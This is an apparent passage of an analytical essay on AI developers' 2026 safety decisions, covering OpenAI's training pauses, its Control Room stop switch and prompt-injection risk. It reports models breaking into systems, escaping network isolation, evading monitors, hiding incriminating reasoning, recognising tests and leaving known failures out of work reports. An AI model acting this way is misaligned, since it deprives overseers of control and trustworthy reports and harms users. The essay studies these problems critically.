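The 85% figure measures the drop in questions the classifier blocks. It does not measure how many dangerous questions the classifier now misses, so it does not show how safe the wider access is. In an invented example, the old classifier blocks a million questions a month, including all 100 dangerous ones, and the new one blocks 150,000. The company could report an 85% reduction whether the new classifier caught 99 of the dangerous questions or only 80. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would still generally react to harmful content and research with dangerous uses, but its announcement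 gives no rate.

Commercial pressure mostly favors looser filters, because customers notice when a model refuses a harmless question, while a dangerous answer may go unnoticed. Many customers had complained that Fable 5's safeguards were too broad. The June repair to the cybersecurity filter went against this pressure by blocking more harmless requests, but it took a government order to get it made.

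### OpenAI's first pause

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks without being ordered to. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that the pause covered certain advanced work in which models could run code or reach the internet. On 7 August, the company also paused any internal work on its next model, Astra, that did not meet stricter security requirements, though it still intended to release the model. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the Astra pause may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over its cyber capabilities.

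Before restarting the affected work, OpenAI wanted isolated training environments, tighter control of network access, broader monitoring and stricter standards for how models behave. Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, said staff could not continue the work until it met these requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. OpenAI wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

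Anthropic took the opposite position in the same month, although its models and recent accidents were similar. It argued in a 186-page report that it would not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards set out there.

On 1 September, OpenAI published test results to support Astra's release. Two days later it added another in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). All of them compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model:

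| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forbidden requests refused in cyber jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Share of tests modelled on the July break-in in which the model went after off-limits systems | 56% | 0% |
| Warnings for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks | – | About half as many as Sol |

In the first test, the share of forbidden requests that the model failed to refuse fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of 4.8. In the second, the bad behaviour disappeared. In the third, which is closest to ordinary work, warnings only halved. OpenAI's earlier training against scheming also produced the smallest improvement on the most realistic test.

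A model can score zero and still pose a real risk, just as a system can after a clean pilot. Astra may also have recognised some of the traps. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, describes the model as highly aware of being tested, sometimes without showing it in its written reasoning.

Astra behaved better in these tests but was harder to monitor. OpenAI found that it had more control over its written reasoning than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When researchers told it to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded, even while carrying out certain kinds of sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that the model was hiding messages inside ordinary text and stresses that most of these findings come from tests in which researchers asked for evasion. But if the warnings in the third test depended partly on the model's written reasoning, some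 of the fall in warnings could have occurred because that reasoning contained less incriminating information.

OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient and began releasing Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that selected organisations would get it first, followed within days by paying ChatGPT customers and software developers. OpenAI initially limited the advanced cybersecurity functions to testers and relied mainly on the repair to make the other functions safe.

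### Agents that read other people's text

OpenAI also claims that Astra resists *prompt injection* much better than Sol did. In this attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The attacker doesn't need an account with the developer, so banning abusive customers or vetting new ones does little to prevent it, though these measures help against jailbreaks. The victim is usually an honest customer whose agent has access to her files or bank account.

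The company says Astra was also much less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls in realistic browsing and office tasks. The overview gives no figures for these claims, and a buyer would need them because an agent may face many attacks. For example, if a hypothetical improvement cut the share of attacks that succeed from 10% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 50 independent attacks over a year would fall from over 99% to about 40%. A company might accept that risk for an agent that only summarises public web pages, but probably not for one that can pay invoices.

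The break-even rule from the beginning has to change here, because attackers respond to use:

*successful attacks = number of users × attacks per user × share of attacks that work*

If attacks per user stayed constant, the improvement in the example would allow ten times as many users before successful attacks exceeded their old level. But agents become a more attractive target as more people use them. If attackers tried twice as often per user, successful attacks would return to their old level with only five times as many users. Attackers can also keep trying new methods against a released agent, so the success rate a developer measured before release may soon be out of date.

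OpenAI limits what Astra can do alone by running a monitor alongside it that can stop a task if the model seems to be doing something nobody authorised. In ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, users may then have to review the action before the agent continues. In other companies' software that uses the model, the task simply stops.

OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. If most interruptions are false alarms, users may start approving actions without reading them. Stopping the task avoids this problem but makes the agent less useful.

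### The second pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, a research model in training got past the company's network controls. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* adds that the model contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home's (2026) account of OpenAI's 18 November post.

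Network isolation had been one of the conditions for ending the first pause, so the August repair had failed in one of its aims. Another part of the repair, an AI monitor that watches models during training, caught the incident, whereas OpenAI had taken a week to learn of the July break-in.

The second repair was simpler and stricter. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, so a model that escapes its immediate environment should have less to reach. It also built a central switch called Control Room. The software running a model in a research task must get permission from Control Room before the model can produce more output, and OpenAI can refuse. Any task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification.

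The Insider reports that a model stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and that OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, models in advanced research stop working until it recovers. This is a better design than letting everything through when a safeguard breaks.

The 35 seconds start only once a person or the monitor orders a stop. OpenAI said in August that its monitoring should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If detection and review still take that long, eliminating the 35-second delay will hardly matter. The monitor can now order a stop itself, which should help much more, but only with behaviour it can detect.

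OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. It issued its public statement about this on 23 October, as reported in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Outsiders therefore had little chance to question the repair before OpenAI relied on it.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations deep access to its internal models and systems. The research institute METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run. Apollo Research will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect this. The organisations will report their findings, but OpenAI still decides whether to continue.

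### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

In late September OpenAI held back an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns about how well the model kept to its authorised scope and reported its work. It never released that model. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as thezvi quotes it, reports mixed results for the replacement. On most alignment tests, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. For example, an agent might tell a user that it had finished a database migration without mentioning that it could not copy some of the records.

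This is close to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-6.1. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but only GPT-6.1's scores on the same tests could show that. In this respect, however, it was worse than the version customers already had. Honest reporting is important to an agent's safety because users who can't watch every step have to rely on its account of what it did.

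The new models were also easier to jailbreak at first, so OpenAI changed when they refuse high-risk requests. According to thezvi, this partly solved the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading OpenAI's monitoring in some tests. Because thezvi expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow, he takes similar alignment scores as a sign that OpenAI is falling behind.

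As with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI went ahead with the general release but compensated for uncertain evidence about the model by giving fewer people access to its most dangerous abilities. At launch, it planned to offer a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a smaller group that it approves separately. It also expanded its monitoring.

### Competition, money and staff

Competition could explain the timing of GPT-6.2. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and that it advertised the new model as better than Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work, at a fraction of the cost. But the release also followed nearly two months of safety work, and OpenAI may have released the model because that work was finished. A clearer test would be a case in which the safety work was finished but no rival was about to make news,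 or one in which a rival was about to make news but the work was unfinished.

Competition does not explain the August pause as easily. OpenAI stopped some of its work while its main rival said it had no need to, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. A company that cared only about its competitive position would have had little reason to pause.

OpenAI might still have had other selfish reasons for the pause. Several senior safety staff had recently left the company, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that he considered the pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that more researchers would have left without it. Losing its best researchers also makes a developer fall behind, so a short pause can help its business if it persuades them to stay.

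Legal and political pressure grew in the autumn. California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI said its agreements with outside evaluators supported commitments it had made in a White House accord. The pressure may explain these agreements better than it explains the pauses, which began earlier.

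The pauses show that leaders will delay work because of some visible problems, which commenters on Wei Dai's argument had doubted. But the first lasted only two weeks for most of the affected training and the second only 11 days, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI would do if a repair took a year. Freedman expects the length of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for companies to verify alignment internally.

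Anthropic also waited. According to InfoCom, it delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks and said it made this decision independently of any security incidents. If that is accurate, developers can hold back for reasons other than visible failures.

OpenAI says that it lost ground to competitors because of its September pause. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company's leaders gave this as a reason for common safety standards. They also complained that OpenAI must make such choices without knowing whether other developers take comparable precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's model supports this complaint because it implies that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide what they build. OpenAI would also benefit if its rivals had to pause whenever it did.

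### Models that stay inside the company

Some future models may never reach the public. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of discussions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Staff said that unreleased models were more capable than anything on the market but harder to control in internal tests. The companies were considering options that included keeping future models in-house and no longer training even more advanced ones. Neither company had announced a general halt, and OpenAI put a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol into ChatGPT the day before the report appeared.

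As Anthropic pointed out, keeping a model inside the company does not eliminate its risk. A company that withholds a model from customers but lets it write code and run experiments has already deployed it in one of the riskiest settings. OpenAI's July and September incidents both happened during testing or training, before any customer was involved. Internal models may even have weaker safeguards than public ones. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

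OpenAI's November proposal for common standards would cover this stage as well, because it applies before developers build more powerful systems, not just before they release them. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor what its models do. OpenAI proposed this less than two weeks after releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's own tests found was in some respects harder to monitor than its predecessor.
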